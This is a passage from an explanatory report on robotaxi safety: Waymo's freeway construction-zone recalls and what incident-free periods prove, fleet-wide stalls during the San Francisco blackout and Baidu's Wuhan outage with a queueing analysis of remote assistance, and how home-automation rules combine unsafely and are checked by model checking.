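| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
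| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Freeway pause, recall of 3,871 cars, software update from 16 June, return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | California's order of 11 November, nationwide freeway pause, recall of 4,488 cars |

The April and May incidents had different causes. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software either prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks or failed to recognise the roadworks at all. Better information about planned closures would help with the ramps, but would not necessarily correct the software's priorities when a car is already beside the cones.

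The June update addressed both causes. It made the car better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the car slow down if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote assistance could do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the last car received the update four days later.

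The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's DMV cited three cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, which Potter dates to 5 November. It also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. The freeway ban it imposed through Waymo's permit on 11 November covers both driverless testing and passenger trips.

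Waymo filed its new recall on 19 November and reported no collisions or injuries in any of that autumn's closed-lane incidents. This is good news, but eleven harmless entries are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if each entry had a one-in-five chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 9% chance of eleven in a row without an injury. The absence of a crash also doesn't show how close a car came to workers or how fast it was going. A passenger whose car drove into roadworks in May told CBS News that he thought he would die as it sped up despite the signs and lights.

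### What a quiet period proves

The chance of seeing no faults for n weeks is e^(−rn), where r is the average number of faults a week. The same formula gives the chance of driving without a fatal crash. If a fault appeared about once a week before the fix, the chance of two weeks without it is about 14% even if the fix did nothing, and the chance of three is about 5%. A partial fix is even harder to rule out. If the fix only halves the rate, the chance of two weeks without the fault is about 37%.

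Waymo's freeway record shows that much longer quiet periods can also mislead. Its cars returned on 25 June, and the autumn count begins on 1 October. If there were no incursions in between, the cars went 14 weeks without one. Before the update, incursions occurred on three dates in less than six weeks, or roughly one date every two weeks. At that rate, the chance of 14 weeks without an incursion is e^(−7), or about one in a thousand. An engineer who saw this figure in September could have concluded that the update had worked.

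The formula assumes that only the fix changes r, but r also depends on the number and kind of closures the cars meet. Waymo added Austin to its freeway service in September, and roadworks vary with the season. The update may have fixed the failure at some layouts but not at others that the cars rarely met during the summer. Later software releases could also have changed the behaviour, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.

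The calculation uses dates rather than individual incidents because the seven cars in May were not independent tests. They ran much the same software and entered roadworks in the same area on the same day, so whatever caused one car's error was likely to cause the same error in the others. Similarly, if a hundred cars pass one row of cones correctly, engineers learn little about how the fleet will handle a different row.

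Counting encounters instead of weeks deals with much of this. For school buses, Waymo would need to report how often its cars met a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and how often they passed it illegally. For freeways, it would need to report how many separate closures its cars passed and how many they entered. Both sets of counts should be broken down by software release and type of situation, since performance at ramp closures does not show how the cars handle cones between lanes.

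The formula n ≈ 3/r for miles without a fatal crash also works for encounters, provided they are independent. Suppose the cars used to pass one in every 500 stopped school buses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen to one in 5,000 or lower, they would need 15,000 encounters in a row without passing a bus. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses every school day would reach that number in about three weeks during term, but it would take much longer in summer, when few school buses run.

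The cars' own logs can't supply these numbers alone. Waymo lists failure to recognise construction as a cause of the May incidents, and a car that does not recognise a closure may not record that it met one. Its worst failures would then be missing from the counts of both incidents and encounters. An analyst could avoid this by matching the cars' positions to highway agencies' schedules of lane closures. Where school districts have installed cameras on buses, the footage could provide a similar outside record for stop arms.

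### Narrowing the domain or repairing the behaviour

While a company works on a repair, it can narrow its cars' operational design domain (the conditions in which they are allowed to drive) so that they no longer meet the situation they mishandle. Taking the cars off freeways is a particularly reliable way to do this because the map shows where every freeway is, so even a car that cannot recognise a closed lane can avoid them. Some passengers have slower trips as a result, but Waymo's service on ordinary streets still provides more than half a million trips a week.

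Floods are harder to exclude. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first limits were too loose. Such limits depend on predicting where the water will be. They make sense only if Waymo can identify where and when its cars should not drive more reliably than the cars can handle flooded roads.

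For school buses, the limit could be a time of day. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were being picked up and dropped off, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. The January incident happened at 7:55 in the morning, so Waymo still had cars on the road at pick-up time. A pause at those hours would have been easy to enforce and would have protected children from this fault, but Waymo would have had to suspend service during the morning rush. Some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall.

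The case for a temporary pause was still strong. Waymo knew of a specific fault, did not yet know whether it had removed every cause, and could have resumed driving at those hours once it had evidence from elsewhere. A permanent exclusion is harder to justify, because robotaxis share ordinary streets with school buses and will have to deal with them eventually.

Restricting where cars can drive makes it harder to judge whether a repair has worked. Cars that stay off freeways don't encounter freeway closures, so a clean record during the ban is no evidence that the software has improved. Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which can provide the missing encounters at lower risk. When a specialist brakes early to prevent harm, engineers have to simulate the rest of the encounter to estimate what the car would have done.

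California's DMV says it will keep the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Because two rounds of corrections have already failed, a few weeks of testing without incident should not be enough. The most useful evidence would be a high success rate over many different closures, including layouts engineers did not use to develop the repair. Waymo could then return in steps, starting on stretches with no scheduled works and adding others as its cars handle more closures successfully. On 30 November Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and that its freeway trips remained suspended.

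## What happens when driverless cars cannot go on, one at a time or all at once?

Waymo's cars caused trouble by driving into closed freeway lanes, but a driverless car can also cause trouble by stopping. Engineers intend it to stop when it cannot continue safely, and this usually works for one car on a quiet street. But in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, many cars from a single fleet stopped on the same evening. They blocked main roads in both cities, and in San Francisco they also blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

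### How one car stops

The sequence begins when the automated driving system detects a problem, such as a failed sensor or computer, a lost data connection, or a situation ahead that the software cannot interpret.

If the equipment works but the scene is ambiguous, the car can ask remote assistance for help. Waymo described this step in a February 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. Waymo's cars ask even when they could confidently proceed. An answer takes seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car settles the question before anyone replies. The delay matters little while the car is still moving, but at traffic lights that had lost power, a Waymo car that asked for confirmation waited at the junction until a person answered.

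If nobody answers or the connection fails, the car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several companies told the senator's staff their cars typically do this by pulling over. Pulling over requires working sensors, steering and brakes, and an empty stretch of kerb. A car that can no longer detect what is in the next lane may do less harm by braking where it is. A car with a more serious fault is therefore more likely to stop in traffic.

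Experts disagree about whether a stop in traffic should count as a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition of that term in SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation. He says that if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must manage without one.

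A stopped car usually drives on once it receives an answer or the obstacle clears. Otherwise somebody has to move it. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had never used it outside training. If remote measures fail, a roadside crew drives or tows the car away. Waymo tells passengers to stay belted while they wait, though they may get out if they think it best.

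### Why a safe stop can block a street

In an invented example, a robotaxi stops for two minutes on a street with one lane in each direction. Cars arrive behind it at a rate of 600 an hour and cannot pass, so twenty are queuing by the end. At seven metres per car, the queue is 140 metres long. If the previous junction is 100 metres back, the queue blocks the cross street too. The robotaxi has hit nobody and its passenger is safe, but another robotaxi on the cross street may now have to stop, and a second queue forms behind it.

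Disruption can grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because drivers can get around one blocked street but not ten. A safety case for a single car can treat a stop as the end of the danger, but one for a fleet also has to cover how many cars are likely to stop at once, where they will stop, and how fast the company can clear them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo programs its cars to do the same. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

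The software sometimes sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time too many cars sent requests at once. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) dates the surge in requests to about 5 pm and says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the hours before. It suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

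The city noticed problems earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represent the views of the police, fire and emergency departments, report that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for more fire engines. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, as saying that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately". The city's and Waymo's accounts can both be accurate, because Waymo dated the trouble by the volume of requests, and one car in front of a substation can obstruct a fire crew while hardly changing that volume.

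The worst cases came around the time of the suspension. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo car blocked the whole street and delayed one of their units. Also at 5:32, the city sent the robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area, and it repeated the message five minutes later. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

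Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency call centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes five texts in three hours, listing locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset where cars were blocking traffic.

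The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff put running their own service ahead of writing reports. The most reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but cars already on the road still have to cross dark junctions to return.

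Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 53 hours. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have stopped that long at fewer than one in four of the dark signals they crossed. The software handled most junctions without a long stop, but the fleet was large enough for the remaining stops to congest the city.

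Two figures from that evening are often reported misleadingly. Robotaxis stopped over 1,500 times, but the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. SFCTA also writes that people had to retrieve a car by hand 63 times, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead mentions 63 reported cars stopped in intersections awaiting instructions. The number of cars that stopped in intersections could be lower than 63, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, or much higher if it includes cars that later drove off by themselves.

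### Too many questions or no signal?

CBS News instead reports that the cars stopped because the mobile network failed along with the power and they lost contact with Waymo. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this account two days after the outage. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" delayed some of the confirmations. Waymo's later blog post and its filing to the regulator mention only the flood of requests.

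The flood of requests was probably the main cause. A car with no connection cannot send a request, so if most cars had lost contact, remote staff would have received fewer requests. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo again said that requests had overwhelmed the system. But poor coverage could have made the overload worse. If pictures from a car arrive slowly, each answer takes longer, so the same staff can answer fewer requests. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how many requests failed or timed out for lack of a connection.

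Which repair is worth making depends on why the cars stalled. Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars in such an area don't need to ask remote assistance at a dark light. If the cars stalled because they sent too many requests, this should remove much of the problem. But the cars have to receive the blackout message, and they wouldn't if the mobile network failed first. A car could guard against that by inferring the blackout itself, for instance after three dark signals in a row.

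Waymo also promised to keep a line open for the city during large events and, according to SFCTA, has given its hotline staff more training and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the company's Sam Cooper admitting that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city. Dispatchers had a similar problem on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company then as well.

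### A queue with 70 people answering

Whether about 70 remote staff are enough for Waymo's whole fleet depends on how often the cars request help, which every company that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose. The calculation below therefore assumes that 800 cars are in the blackout, 70 staff help only those cars, each answer takes 30 seconds, and a car stands still from when it requests help until it gets an answer.

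Seventy staff who each need half a minute per answer can give 140 answers a minute. Suppose each of the 800 cars stops for half a minute to get help after every eight minutes of driving. Each car then spends a seventeenth of its time stopped, so at any moment about 47 cars are stopped and 47 staff are busy with them. No car has to wait for a free person.

Now suppose each car requests help after every four minutes of driving. With unlimited staff, a ninth of the fleet, or 89 cars, would be stopped at any moment. But 70 people can help only 70 cars at once, so a backlog forms. It grows until only 560 cars are moving, because together they send 140 requests a minute, the most the staff can handle. The other 240 cars are stopped, with 70 getting help and 170 waiting for it.

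So the cars request help twice as often, and five times as many of them stand still. The number standing starts to rise faster when T, the interval between a moving car's requests, falls below about 5.2 minutes. At that interval, 70 cars are standing, the other 730 send 140 requests a minute, and all 70 staff are just busy. Above it, the number standing is 800 × 0.5/(T + 0.5), which rises slowly as T falls. Below it, the number is 800 − 140T, so each minute cut from T strands another 140 cars.

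| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Average time per stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 47 | 30 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 62 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 240 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 380 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |

If 40 minutes is typical of an ordinary day, only ten of the 70 staff are busy, and the company seems to have far too many. Its daily figures don't show that a tenfold rise in requests would strand almost a third of the fleet.

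Slower answers have a similar effect. If each car sends a request every six minutes and poor coverage lengthens each answer from 30 seconds to 40, the staff can give only 105 answers a minute. That is enough to keep 630 cars moving, and the number standing still rises from 62 to 170. A partly failing mobile network could have caused a jam on a busy evening in this way, even though most cars were still connected.

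This sketch overstates the strain on staff in some ways and understates it in others. Not all of the 829 cars were out at the same time, and Waymo's cars resolve most questions without an answer. But the staff also serve other cities, and not all of them are qualified for every kind of request. Requests also arrive in clusters, so short queues form before the threshold is reached. The sketch also leaves out the effect of the jam itself. A stopped car can block others and give their software new reasons to ask, which shortens the interval further. Smith adds that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what the shortage of staff alone would explain.

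Ordinary faults seldom push a fleet over such a threshold, but the power cut was a common-cause failure that affected the cars in several ways at once. It darkened traffic signals, which made the cars request human help, and it probably weakened the network that carried the replies. It also cut power to some of Waymo's facilities, and for that reason alone the company had begun to recall cars at about 3 pm. The city's emergency services had to deal with stalled cars while they were also busy with people stuck in lifts and building alarms. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The calculation largely supports him, since every car in it behaves as intended. But somebody also decided that the software should wait for a person at a dark signal, and that rule is part of the car's design.

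### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan has the largest deployment of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000 driverless cars there. Late on 31 March, police began receiving reports that cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, so about a tenth of the fleet may have stopped.

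Some of the cars stopped on the city's ring roads. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site a hundred days later, reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stationary cars. Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could leave safely. The doors did open, but that is little help in the middle lane of an elevated road. Some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, and some reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours.

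Passengers had very different experiences when they called for help. In one man's account, retold in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), his car stuttered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, learned that there was a network fault, and got out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls, and that he dialled customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. As in San Francisco, people had trouble reaching the company while its cars stood in the road.

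The police's preliminary finding of a "system failure" leaves the technical cause open. According to the July commentary in 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought something unexpected had probably set off a safety self-check. The two explanations may describe the same event, since a lost connection could well have set off a self-check. Neither explains why the connection or the check failed.

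The passengers' accounts suggest that the fault was in Baidu's own servers or software. At least one car could still carry a voice call after its driving system had stopped working, and people's own phones worked, so a general failure of the mobile network is unlikely. This evidence is weak, because a voice call needs far less capacity than a driving system's data link and may use a different network. It is also unclear why a faulty cloud service would not have stopped the other cars. They may have been parked or connected to another server, or the police count may have been too low.

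Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. The authorities then stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Robotaxi companies could not add cars, begin new trials or expand to new cities, though Baidu's competitors kept their existing services running. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that authorisations were in force again.

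Apollo Go partly resumed service in three outer districts of Wuhan at the beginning of August. FintecDaily found that customers in one district could complete trips while those in another waited a long time without getting a car, and that the service kept to simpler suburban roads. Starting at the edge of the city limits the harm from another stoppage, because there is less traffic to block. However, by early September Baidu had not published the cause of the earlier stoppage or its corrections, so nobody outside the company and the authorities could judge whether the same fault could stop its cars elsewhere.

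### China's rule for lost connections

China is preparing a mandatory national standard that covers this kind of failure. According to 凤凰网's summary of the draft, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the automated driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using only what is in the car, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. The drafters finished the version for official approval on 16 June 2026, but the standard was not yet binding when the article appeared on 9 July.

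The rule would forbid a design in which a car can't deal with a dark junction unless somebody answers. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the jam in Wuhan. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, they were already carrying out a strategy of their own, and a developer could argue that braking to a halt is "reasonable". That depends largely on how the approved text and its tests define the word. A useful test would cut the connection while the car is in the middle lane of a ring road and require it to reach the shoulder or the next exit. It should also cut the connection to many cars at once, since they may not all fit in the same lay-by.

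### A crowd without a power cut

San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some ran out of charge and had to wait for a tow. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, unplanned road closures.

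These explanations are plausible, and the city's buses also failed badly that night, but the robotaxis made things worse in their own way. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes how, when one broke down at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, a line of others waited behind it instead of driving round. The drivers behind them took a while to realise they had to overtake. Human drivers respond to an obstacle in different ways, and once one pulls out, others follow, but cars with the same software may all wait.

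Smith had also seen robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in December. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked the state for stricter standards afterwards, partly because the manual controls for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed. Waymo's new blackout procedures did not help that night because a crowd had caused the problem.

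### Which remedies would help?

In the assumed San Francisco queue, where each of 800 cars sends a request every four minutes, the company could clear the backlog by having 19 more people on duty, taking 170 cars off the road, or changing the software so that the cars send requests about 23% less often. In a worse emergency, with each car sending a request every two minutes, the company would need 90 more people on duty or 450 fewer cars on the road.

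Spare staff are the simplest addition but a poor main defence. On most days they would have nothing to do, and in a network failure like the one reported in Wuhan they could not reach the cars. Waymo told Markey that its cars send fewer and fewer requests for help per mile and that its staffing will change accordingly. If the company sizes its staff for ordinary days, then as its software improves it will have fewer people per car to respond when an emergency makes every car request help at once.

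Local autonomy, which lets the car decide for itself, works without a connection and for any number of cars. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service and that less human involvement would make them safer. He may be right about dark traffic signals, but the claim needs evidence. Waiting for remote staff to confirm a decision is worthwhile if they often stop a car from making a mistake, but has little value if they nearly always answer yes. Waymo did not state in its letter to Markey how often an answer changed what the car did. In the Austin school-bus case, the software had stopped correctly and the person's answer was wrong, but one case isn't enough to show which is more reliable.

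Withdrawing cars early reduces the number on the road before the queue forms. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. If it had done so at 3 pm, when it was already recalling cars because of power cuts at its own sites, many more would probably have been off the street by the time of the surge. The company would need to start the withdrawal well before the threshold is reached, for example when half of the remote staff are busy, because recalled cars keep sending requests to the staff on the way back.

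Withdrawing robotaxis also removes a form of transport when people still need to travel in an emergency, perhaps more than usual if the trains have stopped. Smith told ABC7 that a city has to get its hospital staff to work and its night cleaners home, so keeping robotaxis off the road on difficult days cannot be a permanent answer. That objection will matter more as more people depend on the cars. For now, losing robotaxis for a few hours is much less serious than delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Early withdrawal would not have helped in Wuhan, though, if the cars stopped without warning.

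The remaining remedy is to plan for the fleet as a whole. San Francisco wants the state to require every robotaxi company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, rehearse it on paper and on the road, and revise it as the fleet grows. The city also wants to know where and for how long cars stop, which Waymo has treated as confidential in its regular reports. In January Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address. That is hard to accept after the next jam, on 4 July, which had a different cause from the blackout Waymo had prepared for.

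A general plan would have been useful on both occasions, because it covers what to do with many stopped cars, whatever has stopped them. It would list places where cars can park without blocking anyone, set out which streets to clear first, and reserve a phone line and recovery crews for the city. But a plan cannot make up for cars that stop in the wrong place. The most urgent change is therefore to make cars able to leave a junction or a fast lane without help whenever their sensors and controls still work. Early withdrawal should come next, since it needs no new technology.

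Stalled robotaxis may become harder to move as their designs change. San Francisco's emergency crews have moved many by getting in and driving them. The city warns in *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that this is impossible with vehicles built without a steering wheel or pedals, which have to be towed. Up to 64 cars needed manual retrieval after the December outage. If all of them had needed towing, ten trucks taking 45 minutes per car would have needed about five hours, assuming they could get through the traffic.

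## How can sensible home automations add up to an unsafe house?

Two home automations that are sensible on their own can together lock the front door during a fire. San Francisco's robotaxis jammed the streets even though most of them behaved as their designers intended, and a house can go wrong in the same way with far fewer parts. Its rules often date from different years and may have been written by different family members. Software can search for dangerous combinations in advance, but it finds only those that break a written safety requirement.

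### A locked door during a fire

Suppose a household has two trigger-action rules:

- Rule A: if the detector senses smoke, turn on the lights and unlock the front door.
- Rule B: if the lights come on while the house is in sleep mode, lock the front door.

Rule A makes it easier for residents to get out and for firefighters to get in. Rule B is for nights when everyone goes to bed without locking the door. It locks the door the first time someone gets up and turns on a light. Sleep mode is a controller setting that indicates the residents are in bed.

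| Step | What happens | Lights | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone is asleep and there is no smoke | Off | Locked |
| 2 | The detector reports smoke, which triggers rule A | Off | Locked |
| 3 | Rule A turns on the lights and unlocks the door | On | Unlocked |
| 4 | The lights report that they have come on, which triggers rule B | On | Unlocked |
| 5 | Rule B locks the door | On | Locked |

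The door is unlocked for perhaps a second. Rule A doesn't run again, because it responds when the detector starts to report smoke, and that has already happened.

Swapping the two commands in rule A changes nothing if the controller finishes each rule before starting the next, because rule B still runs last. If the controller runs rules at the same time, the result depends on which command reaches the lock last. The household might then test its rules five times and see the door stay unlocked every time. An afternoon test would miss the fault because the house isn't in sleep mode. A night test with the lights already on would also miss it, because rule B responds only when they come on.

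### How rules interfere

*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) classifies how one rule can affect another. Two rules form an explicit chain when the action of the first directly triggers the second, as when rule A turns on the lights and this sets off rule B. In an implicit chain, the rules are linked through something they share, such as the temperature of a room. For example, one rule turns on the heater at a voice command, and another opens the windows above 30°C. A burglar who managed to give the voice command could heat the room until the windows opened.

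Rules conflict when they lead to opposite commands and nothing determines the order in which they run, as with rules A and B on a controller that runs them at the same time. In a reversal, a command always triggers another command that undoes it. Wang and colleagues found one published rule that turned on the lights when somebody moved and another that turned them off whenever a light came on.

A loop is a chain of rules that leads back to its start. Many of the published rules in the study run on IFTTT, a web service that connects devices and online accounts. One of these rules phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar, and another added an appointment whenever they missed a call. If the user didn't answer, the two rules would keep triggering each other, causing repeated calls and filling the calendar with pointless appointments.

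One rule can also override a condition in another. A household may want its windows to open in hot weather only when someone is at home, but an older rule without that condition will open them anyway. In a less obvious case, one rule kept an alarm on from ten every morning until the user's phone joined the home Wi-Fi. A second rule turned off the Wi-Fi at 9:55, so the alarm came on even when the user was at home.

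Physical links are harder to spot because neither rule includes the other's device. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes one app that opens a water valve for the fire sprinklers when there is smoke and heat, and another that shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak. When the sprinklers wet the floor, the sensor detects a leak and the second app shuts off their water. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022) describes IoTMon as a tool designed to explore all possible physical interactions among a home's apps.

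Whether such a link matters depends on quantities that don't appear in the rules. A small heater may never warm a draughty room to 30°C in January but do so easily in June. A tool that treats every heater as able to open every temperature-controlled window will give many false warnings, while one that leaves out heat will miss the real cases. Timing also matters. When Yu and Liu (2021) took account of features such as delays and rules that run at the same time, they found nine new types of harmful interaction and confirmed them on two commercial platforms.

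### Checking every sequence of events

Testing by hand covers only the sequences somebody thinks of. In model checking, software explores the states that a simplified model of the house can reach. For the smoke example, the model needs four yes-or-no facts: whether there is smoke, the house is in sleep mode, the lights are on and the door is locked. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The model also keeps a list of rules waiting to run.

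Transitions are the possible steps from one state to another. Smoke may appear at any time, and a person may switch on the lights. If the lights come on in sleep mode, rule B joins the waiting list, and it locks the door when it runs.

The engineer then states a property that should always hold: whenever there is smoke and no rule is waiting to run, the door is unlocked. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is □((smoke ∧ idle) → unlocked), where □ means "at every moment". The simpler □(smoke → unlocked) is too strict. The checker rejects it at step 2, when smoke has just appeared and rule A has not yet run, so any house that locks its door at night would fail. "After smoke appears, the door unlocks at some point" is too lenient, because the door does unlock for a second.

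With this property, the checker reaches step 5 and returns the five steps as a counterexample. The engineer can see from these steps which rule to change. If rule B locks the door only when there is no smoke, this counterexample can no longer occur.

On a controller that runs rules at the same time, the checker could still find another unsafe sequence. Somebody turns on a light just before smoke reaches the detector. Rule B finds no smoke and sends its lock command, but the command is delayed and arrives after rule A has unlocked the door, so the door locks again despite the smoke.

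Celik and colleagues' checker, also called Soteria, reports a similar fault in a demonstration with three apps. Smoke turns on a light, the light changes the house from away mode to home mode, and home mode locks the door.

Safety properties can also contradict each other. The household probably wants the door locked whenever the house is in sleep mode, but unlocked if there is a fire at night. Somebody has to decide that smoke takes priority. They also have to decide what happens after a false alarm, when rule A has left the door unlocked and everyone has gone back to bed.

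The number of states grows quickly as devices are added. Twenty devices that are either on or off have 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels multiply that by 4,500, to about 4.7 billion. Soteria reduces the number by keeping only the distinctions that matter to an app. If an app only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F, the 45 settings can be treated as two, 68°F and everything else.

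The search takes even longer when the responses to different events can overlap in any order. In *IotSan*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018) timed a check of two apps and seven devices. With overlap allowed, checking two events took 56.5 seconds, three took 139 minutes, and four was still unfinished after a week. When they assumed that the house finishes responding to one event before the next arrives, checking seven events took about 16 seconds.

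In several small systems, the faster method found every violation that the slower one did. But it would miss the late lock command in the repaired example, because that fault occurs only when two responses overlap. Even the faster method took more than 23 hours to check 11 events in a house with five apps and ten devices.

### Faults in apps and harm in homes

The studies that established these methods looked for faults in published apps and rules. SmartThings, in the table below, is Samsung's home automation platform.

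| Study | What it checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Celik and colleagues | 65 SmartThings apps against 35 properties | 9 apps broke a property on their own, and 3 of 28 groups did so in combination |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 SmartThings apps in 76 configurations, against 45 properties | 147 violations, 12 of them due to device or communication failures |
| Wang and colleagues | Artificial households with 2 to 60 rules, drawn from 315,393 on IFTTT | At least one harmful interaction in 66% of households when popular rules were more likely to be chosen |

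All nine faulty apps in the first study came from a community forum. None of the 35 official apps failed on its own, which Celik and colleagues attribute to Samsung's strict review. But the faulty combinations included official apps, so reviewing apps one at a time is not enough.

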